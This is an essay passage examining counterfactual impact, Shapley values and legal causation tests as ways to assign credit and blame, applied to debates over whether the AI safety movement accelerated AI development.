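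Sempere thinks the formula can also lead to bad decisions. Suppose Alice and Bob could instead fund two smaller projects, Q and R, which cost $1,000 each and produce 10 units each. Sempere argues that donors who maximise their own counterfactual impact will choose the shared project, P, because each can claim 15 units from it but only 10 from a small project. They would then produce 15 units in total instead of 20. But their choice depends on what each expects the other to do. The table shows the total good produced by each pair of choices.

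| | Bob gives to P | Bob gives to R |
|---|---|---|
| Alice gives to P | 15 | 10 |
| Alice gives to Q | 10 | 20 |

If Alice expects Bob to give to R, she is right to follow the formula and give to Q, because half the price of P buys nothing. Sempere's argument compares a 15 from the first column with a 10 from the second. But if both donors have settled on P, neither gains by switching alone, so they stay at 15. To reach 20, they have to talk to each other and choose as a pair. The formula is useful to one person who knows what others will do, and much less useful to people who are still deciding together.

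Double counting is also a problem when organisations publish their impact. In another of Sempere's invented cases, the Against Malaria Foundation spends $1 million on bednets, which persuades the Gates Foundation to add $400,000 that it would otherwise have spent on something half as valuable. The Against Malaria Foundation can claim $1.2 million of impact and the Gates Foundation $400,000, so their claims total $1.6 million for spending worth $1.4 million. If the charity's money had instead replaced $500,000 from a government, which then spent it on something half as valuable, the claims would total $1 million for spending worth $1.25 million. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI may have encouraged other donors, or it may have replaced money that Musk or somebody else would have given, and nobody has shown which.

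In Sempere's most relevant example for AI, ten people each replicate GPT-2 and make it freely available, and the first release does all the damage, 10 million units. Each person's counterfactual harm is zero, because the other nine would have released it anyway. That is fair for the tenth person, who releases it after the damage is done. It is less clearly right for the first, because the other nine had not yet released anything and might have held back if the first had. Ngo, in *What just happened?*, advises people in this position to assume that they are choosing for many more people than themselves, partly because others will copy them. If he is right about the copying, some of the later releases would not have happened without the first, and the first person's impact is no longer zero.

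### From "whether" to "how much later"

Even if the other nine would certainly have followed, they might have taken another month, in which case the first person brought the damage forward by a month. Most claims that something "would have happened anyway" don't specify when. For example, Leibniz published his calculus in 1684, while Newton gave no full account in print until 1704. Without Leibniz, other mathematicians might have waited up to twenty years longer, unless someone had persuaded Newton to publish sooner. Sempere's zero is a simplification that ignores this possible delay.

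The counterfactual impact of inventing something that somebody else would eventually have made is the value of having it earlier. Suppose an inventor builds a new water pump in 2000, a rival would have built the same pump in 2004, and the pump is worth 10 units a year. By 2030 the world has gained 300 units from the pump, compared with 260 without the inventor, so her impact is 40. By 2050 the totals are 500 and 460, and her impact remains 40 however long people use the pump. If farmers had been slow to buy pumps, her impact would still reach 40 once everyone who wanted one had one.

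The inventor's lead can be shorter or longer than four years. If the pump needs a cheap motor that reaches the market only in 2003, her lead shrinks to one year and her impact to 10. If other engineers build on the pump, their inventions may also come earlier, and if those speed up further inventions, the four-year lead can grow.

Disagreement about the movement's acceleration is largely about which of these cases applies. Ngo thinks that early progress speeds up later progress. He points out that Christiano himself argued that AI would improve AI in a continuous ramp, which implies that an early push has growing effects. People who defended speeding up one input to AI, such as algorithms or investment, usually assumed that another input, such as chips, would eventually limit progress. Ngo calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps", since the limiting factor is always whatever safety-minded people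 haven't yet worked on. His examples include efforts to get US visas for AI researchers, talk of a Europe-wide AI project, and a $400 million investment by the fund Situational Awareness to relieve a bottleneck in chip production. Any one of these might do little harm while the other bottlenecks hold, but they can't all be harmless for that reason if people are working on every bottleneck at once.

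The movement's safety gains should also be compared with what would have happened without it. If universities and governments would have started funding safety research after ChatGPT in any case, part of the movement's contribution is that the research began some years sooner. The value of that head start depends on what the extra years produced before powerful systems arrived. One commenter on Ngo's post says that the only way to conclude that speeding everything up makes it safer is "a kind of accounting fraud", in which people count their good effects as counterfactual and leave out the bad ones. Another replied that the accounting applies in both directions, because even a company that refused to race would have to keep up with the frontier to have any effect on safety. That may be so, but then any harm from keeping up should be counted too. Critics can make the opposite mistake by treating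 the movement as decisive for acceleration while assuming its safety gains would have come anyway.

### Thresholds and expected impact

Dividing a total result by the number of people or dollars that went into it can give a very poor estimate of one actor's impact. In *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, Côté and Steuwer (2022) criticise a shortcut that charity evaluators use, which they call myopic marginalism. The evaluator takes either the average return on past donations or the return on the most recent ones, and assumes that the next dollar will do about as well. This is reasonable for bednets, where each extra net does roughly as much good as the last, but it fails where nothing happens until the effort reaches a certain size.

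Côté and Steuwer's simplest example is a farmer who has to move a rock that takes two people to lift. The first worker to arrive achieves nothing, and the rock moves only when the second joins in, though both work equally hard. If the farmer judged by the first worker's results, she would never hire anyone and the rock would never be moved. They think social change often works the same way. Footbinding lasted for about a thousand years in China because families expected everyone else to go on doing it, and it ended within a generation once a large enough minority had stopped. Judged by its immediate results, persuading the earliest families to stop would have looked worthless or even harmful, while persuading the family that tipped the balance would have seemed to achieve the whole change.

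The usual reply is to use expected impact, which weights each possible impact by its probability. Suppose a campaign will succeed once enough people join, and success is worth 1,000 units. Every number from 1 to 100 seems equally likely to be enough. Forty people have joined without success, so the average return so far is zero. But the campaign must need between 41 and 100 people, so the next person has a 1 in 60 chance of making it succeed, and an expected impact of about 17 units.

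This is the right calculation, but it depends almost entirely on the starting guess. If every number from 1 to 10,000 had seemed equally likely, the same forty people without results would give the next person an expected impact of about 0.1 units. Côté and Steuwer object that in real cases people often don't know where the threshold is, or even how many thresholds there are, and have few comparable past cases to learn from. They accept that rough estimates can still favour some projects over others. They would prefer the Shapley value in principle, but say it requires even more knowledge of what hypothetical groups would have achieved.

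For the same reason, averages are a poor guide to the movement's impact. Safety researchers were a tiny fraction of the people in machine learning, but Amodei's push for a larger GPT-3 was one decision at one company. That push had a far larger effect than any average suggests if his colleagues would otherwise have settled for a smaller model, but hardly any effect if they would have trained the larger one anyway.

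Expected impact also helps with replaceability, because people usually have to act before they know whether anyone else will succeed. The post that quotes MacAskill uses the example of Covid vaccines. By the end of 2020 there were three successful Western vaccines, from Oxford–AstraZeneca, Pfizer–BioNTech and Moderna, so in hindsight each seems to have had almost no counterfactual impact. (A footnote in the post adds that having three vaccines also meant more manufacturing.) But if each team had an independent 50% chance of success beforehand, any given team had a 12.5% chance of being the only one to succeed, which easily justified the cost when a vaccine was worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

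The three shares add up to only 37.5%, while the chance that at least one team succeeds is 87.5%, which the post still sees as a problem. If a vaccine were worth only three times what a team costs, each team would expect to lose money and all three might give up, even though a single team would have been well worth funding. A commenter replied that 12.5% is the right figure only if the other two teams are certain to go ahead. The table shows how the figures change with the number of teams, taking the cost of a team as 1 and the value of a vaccine as 3.

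| Teams that go ahead | Chance of at least one vaccine | Expected benefit added by the last team | Expected benefit of all teams, minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 0.375 | −0.375 |

The best number of teams is one. A team that knows what the others are doing can use the formula to decide correctly whether to go ahead, but the formula doesn't determine which team that should be. If the teams can't talk, each may leave the work to the others, and there may be no vaccine. With something harmful, such as a race between AI companies, the same uncertainty can push every company to act, because each assumes that the others won't stop.

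### Imagining a history that did not happen

Charity evaluators can often estimate what would have happened without a programme by using a randomised trial, in which only some people get the programme. The history of AI happened only once, so there is no control group. Anyone estimating the movement's impact has to imagine a world in which Yudkowsky and Bostrom persuaded nobody, then guess what Hassabis, Musk, Google and many others would have done.

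Reasonable guesses about what would have happened without an actor can lead to opposite verdicts. Suppose two historians agree on what happened. The first thinks there is a 50% chance that others would have scaled up language models just as soon without the movement, a 30% chance that they would have taken a year longer, and a 20% chance that they would have taken three years longer. Her estimate of the expected acceleration is 0.9 years. The second puts the chances at 80%, 15% and 5%, which gives 0.3 years. In the invented figures used earlier, the safety gains lowered the risk of catastrophe by three percentage points and each year of acceleration raised it by four. The first historian finds that the movement raised the risk by a net 0.6 points, and the second finds that it lowered the risk by a net 1.8 points.

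Ngo argues that people exploit this freedom, often without realising it. Someone who wants money, prestige or a sense of having mattered will tend to imagine whichever version of the past without them suits them best. He says this was especially common inside AI companies, where people reasoned about what would have happened if they hadn't done work that they called alignment research. He thinks the argument about using up easy gains early can't be tested, because its defenders can always imagine a history worse than the real one. He compares these arguments to a fund manager's promise to ride a stock-market bubble and sell just before it bursts, since both depend on predicting people whose decisions are linked to one's own.

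Ngo doesn't show that the convenient answers are wrong. Christiano's guess that his own work brought powerful AI forward by only a few days is convenient for him, but it could also be correct. Ngo's remedy is for people to say publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on, and to admit it when events disprove one. This works better for forecasts than for history. If a company justifies a risky release by predicting that a rival is three months behind, and the rival takes a year, the prediction was wrong. No later event can test a claim about what OpenAI would have done in 2019 without Amodei, though emails, budgets and rivals' research plans can make some answers much less likely than others.

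Every other method of sharing out credit also requires imagined histories, usually more of them. With ten actors, the counterfactual formula requires ten imagined worlds, one without each actor. The Shapley value requires an estimate of what every possible group of the ten would have produced, which adds 1,023 groups to the real one. Sempere, who recommends it, acknowledges that it "uses many counterfactual comparisons". Critics who avoid formulas rely on imagined histories too. henryaj calls RLHF and the scaling laws essential for building dangerous AI, which is a claim about what would have happened without them. Ngo's own charge that safety researchers did much to advance the frontier assumes that it would have moved more slowly without them.

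## The Shapley value: shares that add up to the total

Counterfactual impact uses one imagined world for each actor, and the results need not add up to the total. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule that uses every group the actors could have formed, and its shares always add up to the total. Sempere recommended it to effective altruists as a replacement for counterfactual impact. Some objections to the rule are serious, although *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* later called it the "indisputably correct" way to think about counterfactuals when people cooperate.

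### Averaging over every order

The calculation starts with a value function, which gives the total that each possible subset of actors would have produced. In the earlier house fire example, the actors are two neighbours, Nora and Omar, and one fire crew. Any group that contains the crew and at least one neighbour saves the house, which counts as 1. Every other group produces 0.

The value function contains all the assumptions about what would otherwise have happened, so much of the disagreement about the movement is about this function. According to Hao's account of OpenAI, a group without the movement's ideology would not have started the race to build ever larger models, while Ngo's account is that it would still have produced large models, but later.

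An actor's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the total when the actors join one at a time, taken over every order in which they could join. Newton and Leibniz can join in two orders. Whoever comes first adds the whole of calculus and the other adds nothing, so each gets half. With the two piano carriers, the first adds nothing and the second adds the whole move, so each again gets half. Counterfactual impact was zero for each mathematician and the whole move for each carrier. The Shapley value corrects both totals, but nobody can tell from two shares of a half whether either person was replaceable.

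With three actors there are six orders. The table shows what each party to the fire adds in each of them.

| Order of joining | Crew adds | Nora adds | Omar adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew, Nora, Omar | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Crew, Omar, Nora | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Nora, crew, Omar | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Nora, Omar, crew | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Omar, crew, Nora | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Omar, Nora, crew | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

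The crew gets two thirds of the credit and each caller a sixth. By counterfactual impact the crew got everything and the callers nothing.

Listing orders soon becomes tedious, and the general formula groups them. If *n* is the number of actors, *v* the value function, *S* any group that doesn't include actor *i*, and *s* the size of that group, then

*Shapley value of i = the sum, over every such S, of [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]*

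The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the group's members arrive before the actor. They can arrive in *s*! orders, and the remaining actors, who come after, can arrive in (*n* − *s* − 1)! orders. The second bracket is what the actor adds to the group. Nora adds something only when the crew alone has arrived before her, so her share is 1! × 1! / 3!, or one sixth.

For two actors, the formula reduces to a simple rule, which Sempere (2020) describes in terms of bargaining in *Shapley Values II*. Each actor gets the value it would have produced alone, and they split equally any value they produce together beyond the sum of those amounts. In the bednet example, the Against Malaria Foundation would have produced $1 million of value alone and the Gates Foundation $200,000. Together they produced $1.4 million, which is $200,000 more than the sum, so their shares are $1.1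 million and $300,000. The rule also works when actors produce less together than the sum of what each would produce alone. In the case where the charity's money replaced $500,000 from a government, the two would have produced $1 million and $500,000 alone but produced only $1.25 million together. They split the $250,000 shortfall equally, so the charity's share is $875,000 and the government's is $375,000.

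### The four axioms

Shapley showed that only one rule satisfies four conditions, known as axioms.

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total.
- Symmetry: two actors who would add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- Null player: an actor who would add nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Additivity: if two results are combined into one total, each actor's share of the combined total is the sum of its shares of the two results.

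Only one rule satisfies these axioms. If a result needs every member of some group and nobody else, outsiders get nothing, by the null-player axiom. The members are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal shares, and by efficiency those shares add up to the whole. Every value function is a sum of simple results like this one, some with a minus sign, so additivity settles the remaining cases. *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria in Cost Sharing Games* (2014) describes the Shapley value this way.

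The fire can be treated as a rescue that needs the crew and Nora, plus one that needs the crew and Omar, minus one that needs all three. Without the subtraction, the full group would be counted as saving the house twice. Each of these rescues is split equally among the people it needs, so the crew's share is ½ + ½ − ⅓, or two thirds, and Nora's is ½ − ⅓, or one sixth, as in the table.

Sempere's 2019 post states the axioms a little loosely. It calls additivity "order indifference", a name that fits the averaging over orders, but additivity is about combining separate results. The post also wrongly says that the null-player axiom follows from the other three. Splitting the total equally among everybody satisfies those three, yet it gives an equal share to a person who had nothing to do with the result.

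Because Shapley values are additive, one can judge the movement by calculating its share of the acceleration and its share of the safety gains separately, converting both into a common unit and subtracting. This works only if the two can be added. If a year of acceleration does less harm when the safety field is larger, the harm and the gains interact, and the value function has to describe them together.

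Other rules also have reasonable properties. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (2026), on paying people whose work feeds into AI-generated content, objects that Shapley shares are generally not an equilibrium. In the fire, the crew and Nora together get five sixths, but they could have saved the house without Omar, so they would do better to leave him out. The core is the set of divisions that give no group a reason to break away. Here the only such division gives everything to the crew, as counterfactual impact does. The core might suit someone who has to keep a team together, but it is less attractive to someone who thinks the person who phoned deserves thanks.

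### Sempere's case for it

In Sempere's example, ten people each release GPT-2, and the total damage is 10 million units. Each person's counterfactual impact is zero because the damage would have happened without them, so by that measure none of them is to blame. In the Shapley calculation, whoever comes first in an order adds all the damage. Each person comes first in a tenth of the orders, so each is responsible for 1 million units, and the ten shares add up to the full 10 million.

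The rule also assigns 1 million to someone who releases a copy a year later, when there is no damage left to do. Sempere discussed a similar problem in 2020, in which five people stand on a platform and four are enough to save a hundred miners. He gave each person a fifth of the credit if all five saw the danger at once, but if four were already there when another arrived, he gave those four a quarter each and the latecomer nothing. That seems right, but he reached it by treating the four earlier decisions as settled, so someone has to decide which choices were still open.

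Another of Sempere's examples is a job worth 100 units to the world, which any of several idle applicants could do equally well. Counterfactual impact gives the organisation 100 and every applicant zero. With three applicants, the organisation's Shapley value is 75 and each applicant's is 8.33. The organisation adds 100 in every joining order except the quarter in which it comes first, when there is nobody to do the job yet. With *n* applicants its share is therefore *n*/(*n* + 1). Sempere guessed (*n* − 1)/*n*, which would be correct only if *n* also counted the organisation. The figures he prints for seven applicants, 85.71 and 2.38, are those for six. With seven, the organisation gets 87.5 and each applicant about 1.79.

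The Shapley value gives more of the credit to whoever created a job when more people could have done it. This matters for the disagreement over whether anyone else would have scaled up language models. If many engineers could have trained GPT-3 but only one company was willing to pay, most of the credit or blame goes to the people who made the company willing.

The Shapley value is also harder to game than counterfactual impact. If X kills someone whose life is worth 100 units and Y revives them, X's counterfactual impact is zero, because Y undid the harm, and Y's is +100. Ozzie Gooen, whom Sempere quotes, points out that the pair could do this a hundred times and ask for payment each time. Their Shapley values are −50 and +50, so together they would earn nothing. Ngo's complaint that Anthropic races to fix what earlier racing caused is a milder charge of the same kind.

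Sempere admits that the Shapley value ignores effort. Suppose a project needs $1,000 and 100 hours of work. Peter hears about it and phones Anna, who supplies all the money and does all the work. The project would not have happened without both of them, so each gets half the credit. If Pamela phones Anna instead, and the two split the money and work equally, each still gets half. By the same reasoning, whoever introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel could claim as much credit for the investment as Thiel, if the introduction was necessary. If a second person could have made it, the case has the same structure as the fire, so Thiel's share rises to two thirds and each possible introducer's falls to a sixth.

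That second person gets a sixth for doing nothing, which is perhaps the strangest feature of the method. Sempere gives the example of the Iodine Global Network, a charity that promotes iodised salt. If another organisation would have taken its place, he says, the charity's counterfactual value is zero but its Shapley value is half the benefit. The other half must then go to the organisation that did nothing.

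The result gets stranger as time passes, because both Shapley values keep growing. By 2030 the water pump has given the world 300 units, compared with 260 if only the rival had built it. The inventor's Shapley value is 170 and the rival's is 130, though the rival built nothing. By 2050 the figures are 270 and 230, but the inventor's counterfactual impact is still 40. Dividing the whole value of a technology that was coming anyway therefore gives the pioneers a much larger figure than dividing only the years they saved. The dispute about the movement is usually about acceleration, so the years saved are the natural total to divide.

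### Does maximising one's own share maximise the total?

Sempere also claims that if all actors maximise their own Shapley value per dollar, they maximise the total. In his example, twenty people can either work together on one project that needs all of them and is worth 100 units, or each do a solo project worth 10, for a total of 200. If they start on the joint project and maximise counterfactual impact, nobody leaves, because each person's impact is 100 there and 10 on a solo project. If they maximise Shapley value instead, they all leave, because each person's value is 5 on the joint project and 10 on a solo one, and the total doubles.

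In his informal proof, every dollar is a separate actor. Dollars go first to the projects with the highest Shapley value per dollar, then to the next best, until the money runs out. This produces the largest total value if people can fund projects in small pieces. This method can fail when a project needs all its contributors at once and some of them have nothing else useful to do.

The philosopher Derek Parfit had described such a case decades earlier, in *Reasons and Persons*. A hundred people will die unless four rescuers act together, and there are only four. One of them, call her Ruth, could instead go elsewhere and save 50 others alone. Carter sets out the arithmetic in *Dilemmas*, a short piece for the magazine Philosophy Now. Ruth's share of the joint rescue is 25 lives. If she compares that with the 50 she could save alone, she leaves, and 50 people live instead of 100. Her share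 would be a good guide if the other three had useful alternatives. If each of them could save 20 people alone, splitting up would save 110.

Parfit's better-known case has the opposite structure. A hundred miners are trapped in a flooding shaft, and it takes four people standing on a platform to raise the lift. Ruth could be one of the four, or she could go elsewhere and save ten other people on her own. A fifth rescuer is ready to take her place. If Ruth is one of the four, her share is 25 lives, more than the ten she could save elsewhere. Yet 110 people live if she goes elsewhere, ten more than if she stays.

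The calculation has to include both the fifth rescuer and the ten people Ruth could save elsewhere. If it adds only the fifth rescuer, each of the five gets 20, because any four would be enough, and Ruth still stays because 20 is more than ten. Sempere's 2020 version includes both. Any group of four is worth 100, a smaller group is worth 10 if it includes Ruth and nothing if it doesn't, and all five together are worth 110 if she goes elsewhere and 100 if she stays. Ruth is equally likely to join in any of the five positions. She adds 10 in each of the first three and 100 in the fourth. In the fifth, she adds 10 if she goes elsewhere and nothing if she stays. Her Shapley value is therefore 28 if she goes and 26 if she stays, so she goes.

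The same method works for the rescue that needs all four people. When we count Ruth's option of saving fifty, her Shapley value is 62.5 if she joins the others and 50 if she leaves, so she joins.

It works in general because, once the value function includes what every smaller group could do, Ruth's choice changes only the total for the full group. That total affects her share only in the orders in which she joins last, which are one in *n*. Her Shapley value is therefore a fixed amount plus 1/*n* of the total, so whatever raises one raises the other. Sempere's claim is true in this version, but counterfactual impact ranks Ruth's options in the same order and is much easier to work out.

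This version also loses the advantage he wanted. The donors Alice and Bob are stuck on a shared project worth 15, when two separate projects would be worth 20 in total. If Alice alone switches, the total drops to 10. Her Shapley value, counting both donors' alternatives, drops from 7.5 to 5, so she stays. If shares depend only on what people actually do, she gets 7.5 for staying and 10 for switching, so she switches, and Bob, whose share is now zero, follows. Under that method the donors leave the worse project, but Ruth also leaves the hundred people who needed her. Neither method gets both cases right when people choose separately.

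Engineers face the same problem when designing groups of machines that each pursue a reward. *Distributed control and game design* (2019) shows that, of the rules it considers, only the Shapley value gives rewards that add up exactly to the total. Such rules are usually judged by their price of anarchy, which compares the best possible result with the worst one in which no machine could gain by changing only its own choice. In an example with 20 machines sharing costs, *Optimal Price of Anarchy in Cost-Sharing Games* (2019) found that the best available rule beat Shapley shares by a factor of 1.17 on this measure, and beat rewards based on counterfactual impact by a factor of 1.45. Machines maximising their Shapley shares could therefore still end up with costs at least 17% higher than necessary.

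According to *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019), rewarding each machine for its counterfactual impact has the same price of anarchy as rewarding every machine with the group's total. This makes sense because the two rewards differ only by what the others would have achieved alone, which the machine can't affect. Outside such models, people also bear costs for their effort. *Compensation Design* (2026) shows that when an employer has a limited budget and doesn't know those costs, paying workers their Shapley shares may leave no stable set of choices.

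### Parfit's objection and the decisions still open

Parfit rejected shares of the total altogether. He considered repairing them by also counting how each person changes the others' shares, but each repaired share then equals the person's counterfactual impact. When five people stand on the platform, Ruth's share is 20 lives, but her presence cuts each of the other four shares from 25 to 20, so her repaired share is zero. In the rescue that needs exactly four, her share is 25 and she raises each of the other three from zero to 25, so her repaired share is all hundred lives. Parfit concluded that people should do whatever saves the most lives, and that it is no objection if four people can each truthfully claim the same hundred.

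*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* defends the same view with the example of a debate before three judges. If two of them vote for a speaker, then she and both of those judges each made the difference to her winning, and there is nothing wrong with counting all three. In Sempere's example, saving a life takes a $5,000 donation, a charity to spend it, an evaluator to recommend the charity and a philosopher to popularise the evaluator. The donor's counterfactual impact is one life, but her Shapley value is a quarter of a life, so a life seems to cost $20,000. If the other three have already done their part, her $5,000 saves a whole life, and she would be wrong to give to something half as good because of the $20,000 figure. But if all four still have to spend $5,000 each, the life really does cost $20,000.

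In a comment that Sempere quotes, the philosopher Toby Ord suggested applying the Shapley value only to people whose decisions are still "live" and treating everyone else's decisions as part of the surroundings. He gives the example of a donor who hasn't yet paid but is certain to support a particular charity for family reasons, so his decision is not live. Sempere replies that this rewards people for committing early. A donor who publicly promises money to a favourite charity could then draw in other people's money that would do more good elsewhere.

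In 2014, the charity evaluator GiveWell described a real case involving SCI, a charity treating parasitic worms. GiveWell thought SCI should receive about $6 million, while a donor planning to give it $1 million would have preferred up to $8 million. If GiveWell counted on the gift, it would recommend $1 million less from others, and SCI would end up with $6 million. If the donor kept quiet until the end of the season, SCI would end up with $7 million. Adjusting recommendations for donors' known plans therefore gives donors a reason to hide them. Sempere proposes splitting the gains from cooperating, so that SCI gets half of the donor's million and a charity GiveWell prefers gets the other half. This split assumes the donor has no good alternative. A donor with a better one could fairly ask for more than half.

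Parfit thought that joint effects matter as well as individual ones. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither made a difference, but Parfit held that both acted wrongly because together they killed him. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) reports the philosopher Ben Eggleston's objection that this makes mere participation matter morally, which doesn't fit with Parfit's reasons for rejecting shares. Sempere assigns each shooter half a death, though he isn't sure that this answer is satisfactory.

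### Routes not taken

*It Pays to Brag?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) proves that the conflict between fair shares and good choices is not confined to a few awkward examples. It starts from the fact that there is often more than one way to reach a result. In 1735 Leonhard Euler found the sum of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on, using Newton's identities. Much later, someone gave a simple proof based on Pythagoras's theorem. Newton clearly deserves some credit for Euler's result, but it is not obvious whether Pythagoras deserves any for making another proof possible.

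In their model, a single creator chooses a route and may use other people's earlier work. Each route has its own value function. They look for a rule that gives the creator the most credit for the route with the highest total value, and they show that no such rule can satisfy efficiency, the null-player axiom and additivity together. The result still holds under a weaker condition than additivity, roughly that overlapping contributions earn no extra credit when combined.

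Suppose an engineer can add a feature to a program either by using an existing library, which would be worth 90 without her work and 100 with it, or by writing everything herself, which would produce something worth 10. If she uses the library, her Shapley value is 5 and the library developers' is 95. If she writes everything herself, she gets all 10, so to maximize her own credit she chooses the route worth a tenth as much. Doron-Arad and Mossel show that this loss can be arbitrarily large. When the creator adds nothing to the good route, every rule satisfying their conditions gives her the most credit for the worst route. Even if all the routes are equally valuable, she may get all the credit for one and none for the others.

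The proof depends on showing that the axioms rule out credit from routes not taken. It splits the value function into one part for the route the creator chose and another for the routes she rejected. The second part produced nothing, so the shares of it must add up to zero. Since no share can be negative, each one must be zero, and adding this part back to the first changes nobody's credit. Adding symmetry to the other axioms leaves the Shapley value of the chosen route as the only possible rule.

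Giving up additivity solves the incentive problem. Doron-Arad and Mossel describe a rule that splits the total equally among everyone who could have contributed to any route. Under this rule, the engineer would get 50 for using the library and 5 for writing her own version, so she would choose the library. But the rule is crude, since the person who did nearly all the work gets no more than someone whose contribution no one used. Doron-Arad and Mossel also show that other rules work, so without additivity there is no longer a single fair answer.

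In the model, no group's total is negative and adding a person never lowers a total, so no share falls below zero. These limits matter for the movement because its record includes harm. If shares can be negative, one person's gain can cancel another's loss, and a total of zero no longer means that every share is zero. Treating acceleration and safety gains as two separate positive amounts helps only in part, because some people reduce acceleration. Anthropic may have done so by keeping its early chatbot from the public.

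The other limit is that the theorem holds fixed what each group would have achieved on the chosen route, and Doron-Arad and Mossel say explicitly that counterfactuals may enter when someone defines those amounts. The game that sent Ruth to save the other ten people did this by assigning the ten lives she could have saved to every small group that contained her. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) does something similar for programs that learn by trial and error. Its players are the actions in a single run, and the value of a set of actions depends on how much the outcome would have changed, on average, if the program had replaced them. The Shapley value can therefore take replaceability into account, but only if whoever writes the value function includes it, because the axioms don't supply it.

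### The cost of the calculation

With *n* actors there are 2ⁿ possible groups, counting the empty one, and the exact formula uses the value of every group. Twenty actors require about a million values, and 30 require about a billion. The usual shortcut is to have a computer draw a random order, record what each actor adds in it, and repeat this many times. If an actor's contribution is always either nothing or the whole total, 1,000 random orders give its share with a typical error of at most 1.6 percentage points, and 10,000 orders lower that limit to about half a point. Sempere quotes a machine learning textbook's warning that fewer samples save time but make the estimate less reliable, and that there is no good rule of thumb for how many to use.

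Sampling works well when a program can calculate the value of any group, as it can for the actions in a simulated run. For the history of AI, somebody has to guess each value. A thousand orders of 20 actors could involve more than 10,000 different groups, many of them absurd, such as Nvidia and Bostrom without any AI researchers. Historians could reduce the number of groups by treating several actors as one, but the shares would depend on which actors they combined. Or they could state a short rule, like the one for the fire, and have a computer apply it to every group. The shares would then follow exactly from the rule, and the only uncertainty would be whether the rule is right.

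Historians don't have to agree on a rule before dividing the credit. Sempere suggests calculating the shares under each possible history and averaging them, weighted by how likely each history is. Suppose someone introduced an investor to a company, and there is a 50% chance that nobody else could have done it and a 50% chance that one other person could have. The introducer's share is a half in the first case and a sixth in the second, which averages to a third. The investor's share averages to seven twelfths, and the other person's to one twelfth.

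## Causal responsibility: being a cause, and to what degree

The Shapley value can give a sixth of the credit to someone who did nothing, while counterfactual impact assigns no blame to either of two people who shoot the same man at the same moment. Few people would accept either result as an account of who caused what. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have developed a third family of methods, which first determine whether an actor was a cause of the outcome. Some versions then measure how close that actor came to being decisive.

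### When the "but for" test fails

The main legal test of causation is whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. This applies the counterfactual comparison to a yes-or-no question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains that the test appeals to us because we seem to care whether an act made a difference.

Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, describe a real case in which the test breaks down. During a siege at his London house, a drunk and suicidal barrister aimed a gun at the police, and three marksmen shot him. The post-mortem found wounds to the brain, heart and liver, any one of which would have killed him. He would have died without the first marksman's shot, and the same goes for the other two shots, so by this test none of the marksmen killed him. (An inquest ruled that all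 three had fired lawfully, so calling them causes does not mean blaming them.)

One possible fix is to describe the outcome more precisely. Without the first shot, the barrister would not have died exactly as he did. Lagnado and colleagues reject this because what mattered in the siege was that he died, not when. In the dispute about the movement, though, timing is the main issue. If a model that appeared in 2020 would have appeared in 2022 without the movement, the movement fails the test for "the model exists" and passes it for "the model existed in 2020".

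### A necessary element of a sufficient set

Lawyers have a better test for cases like the siege. An act is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). The set is a group of conditions that all occurred and were together enough to produce the outcome, but would not have been enough without the act. Richard Wright proposed the test in 1985, building on work by H.L.A. Hart, Tony Honoré and J.L. Mackie, according to *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*. *Causation* (Wright and Puppe, 2016) traces the test to John Stuart Mill, who held that the cause of an event is a set of conditions, none of them redundant, although we usually pick out one and call it the cause.

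For the first marksman, one such set contains his shot, the barrister's position, and ordinary facts about bullets and bodies. These conditions were enough to kill the barrister, but would not have been without the shot. The set excludes the other two shots, so they don't affect the comparison. By the same reasoning, all three marksmen count as causes. So do the fire crew and both callers in the earlier house fire example, since the crew with Nora's call is one sufficient set and the crew with Omar's is another. When an outcome has no backup causes, the NESS test and the "but for" test agree.

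Court decisions mostly match the results of the NESS test. In the Anglo-American cases surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts impose liability when each act alone was enough to cause the harm, when any two of three acts were enough, and when every act was necessary. In the last situation, each defendant can be liable for the whole harm. Courts are less consistent about small contributors to a harm that one large contributor would have caused alone. People who think Google and Nvidia would have produced large language models without help would count the movement among these small contributors.

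The NESS test has more trouble when one act causes a harm just before another act would have. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) takes an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's shatters it a moment before Billy's would have. Courts hold the person whose act caused the harm liable and let the other off. But Billy's throw, his accurate aim and the bottle also seem to form a sufficient set, which would make him a cause too. The natural reply is that his set must include a bottle still standing when his rock arrives, and there wasn't one. This gives the right answer, but only because whoever applies the test already knows which rock broke the bottle. Fumerton and Kress (2001) nevertheless wrote in *Causation and the Law*, which is partly about such cases, that no critic had undermined the central thrust of Wright's theory.

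A person can cause an injury and still owe nothing. Wright and Puppe separate causation from what they call the "no worse off" limitation, which applies when the injury would almost certainly have happened anyway through some other condition for which nobody is responsible. They complain that people often confuse this limitation with the test for causation, and the same confusion is common in arguments about AI. "Somebody else would have built it" is a claim about how much worse off the world is, and doesn't show that the person who built it was not a cause. By analogy, the limitation would not help a company whose likely replacement was equally reckless, since the replacement would have been responsible too.

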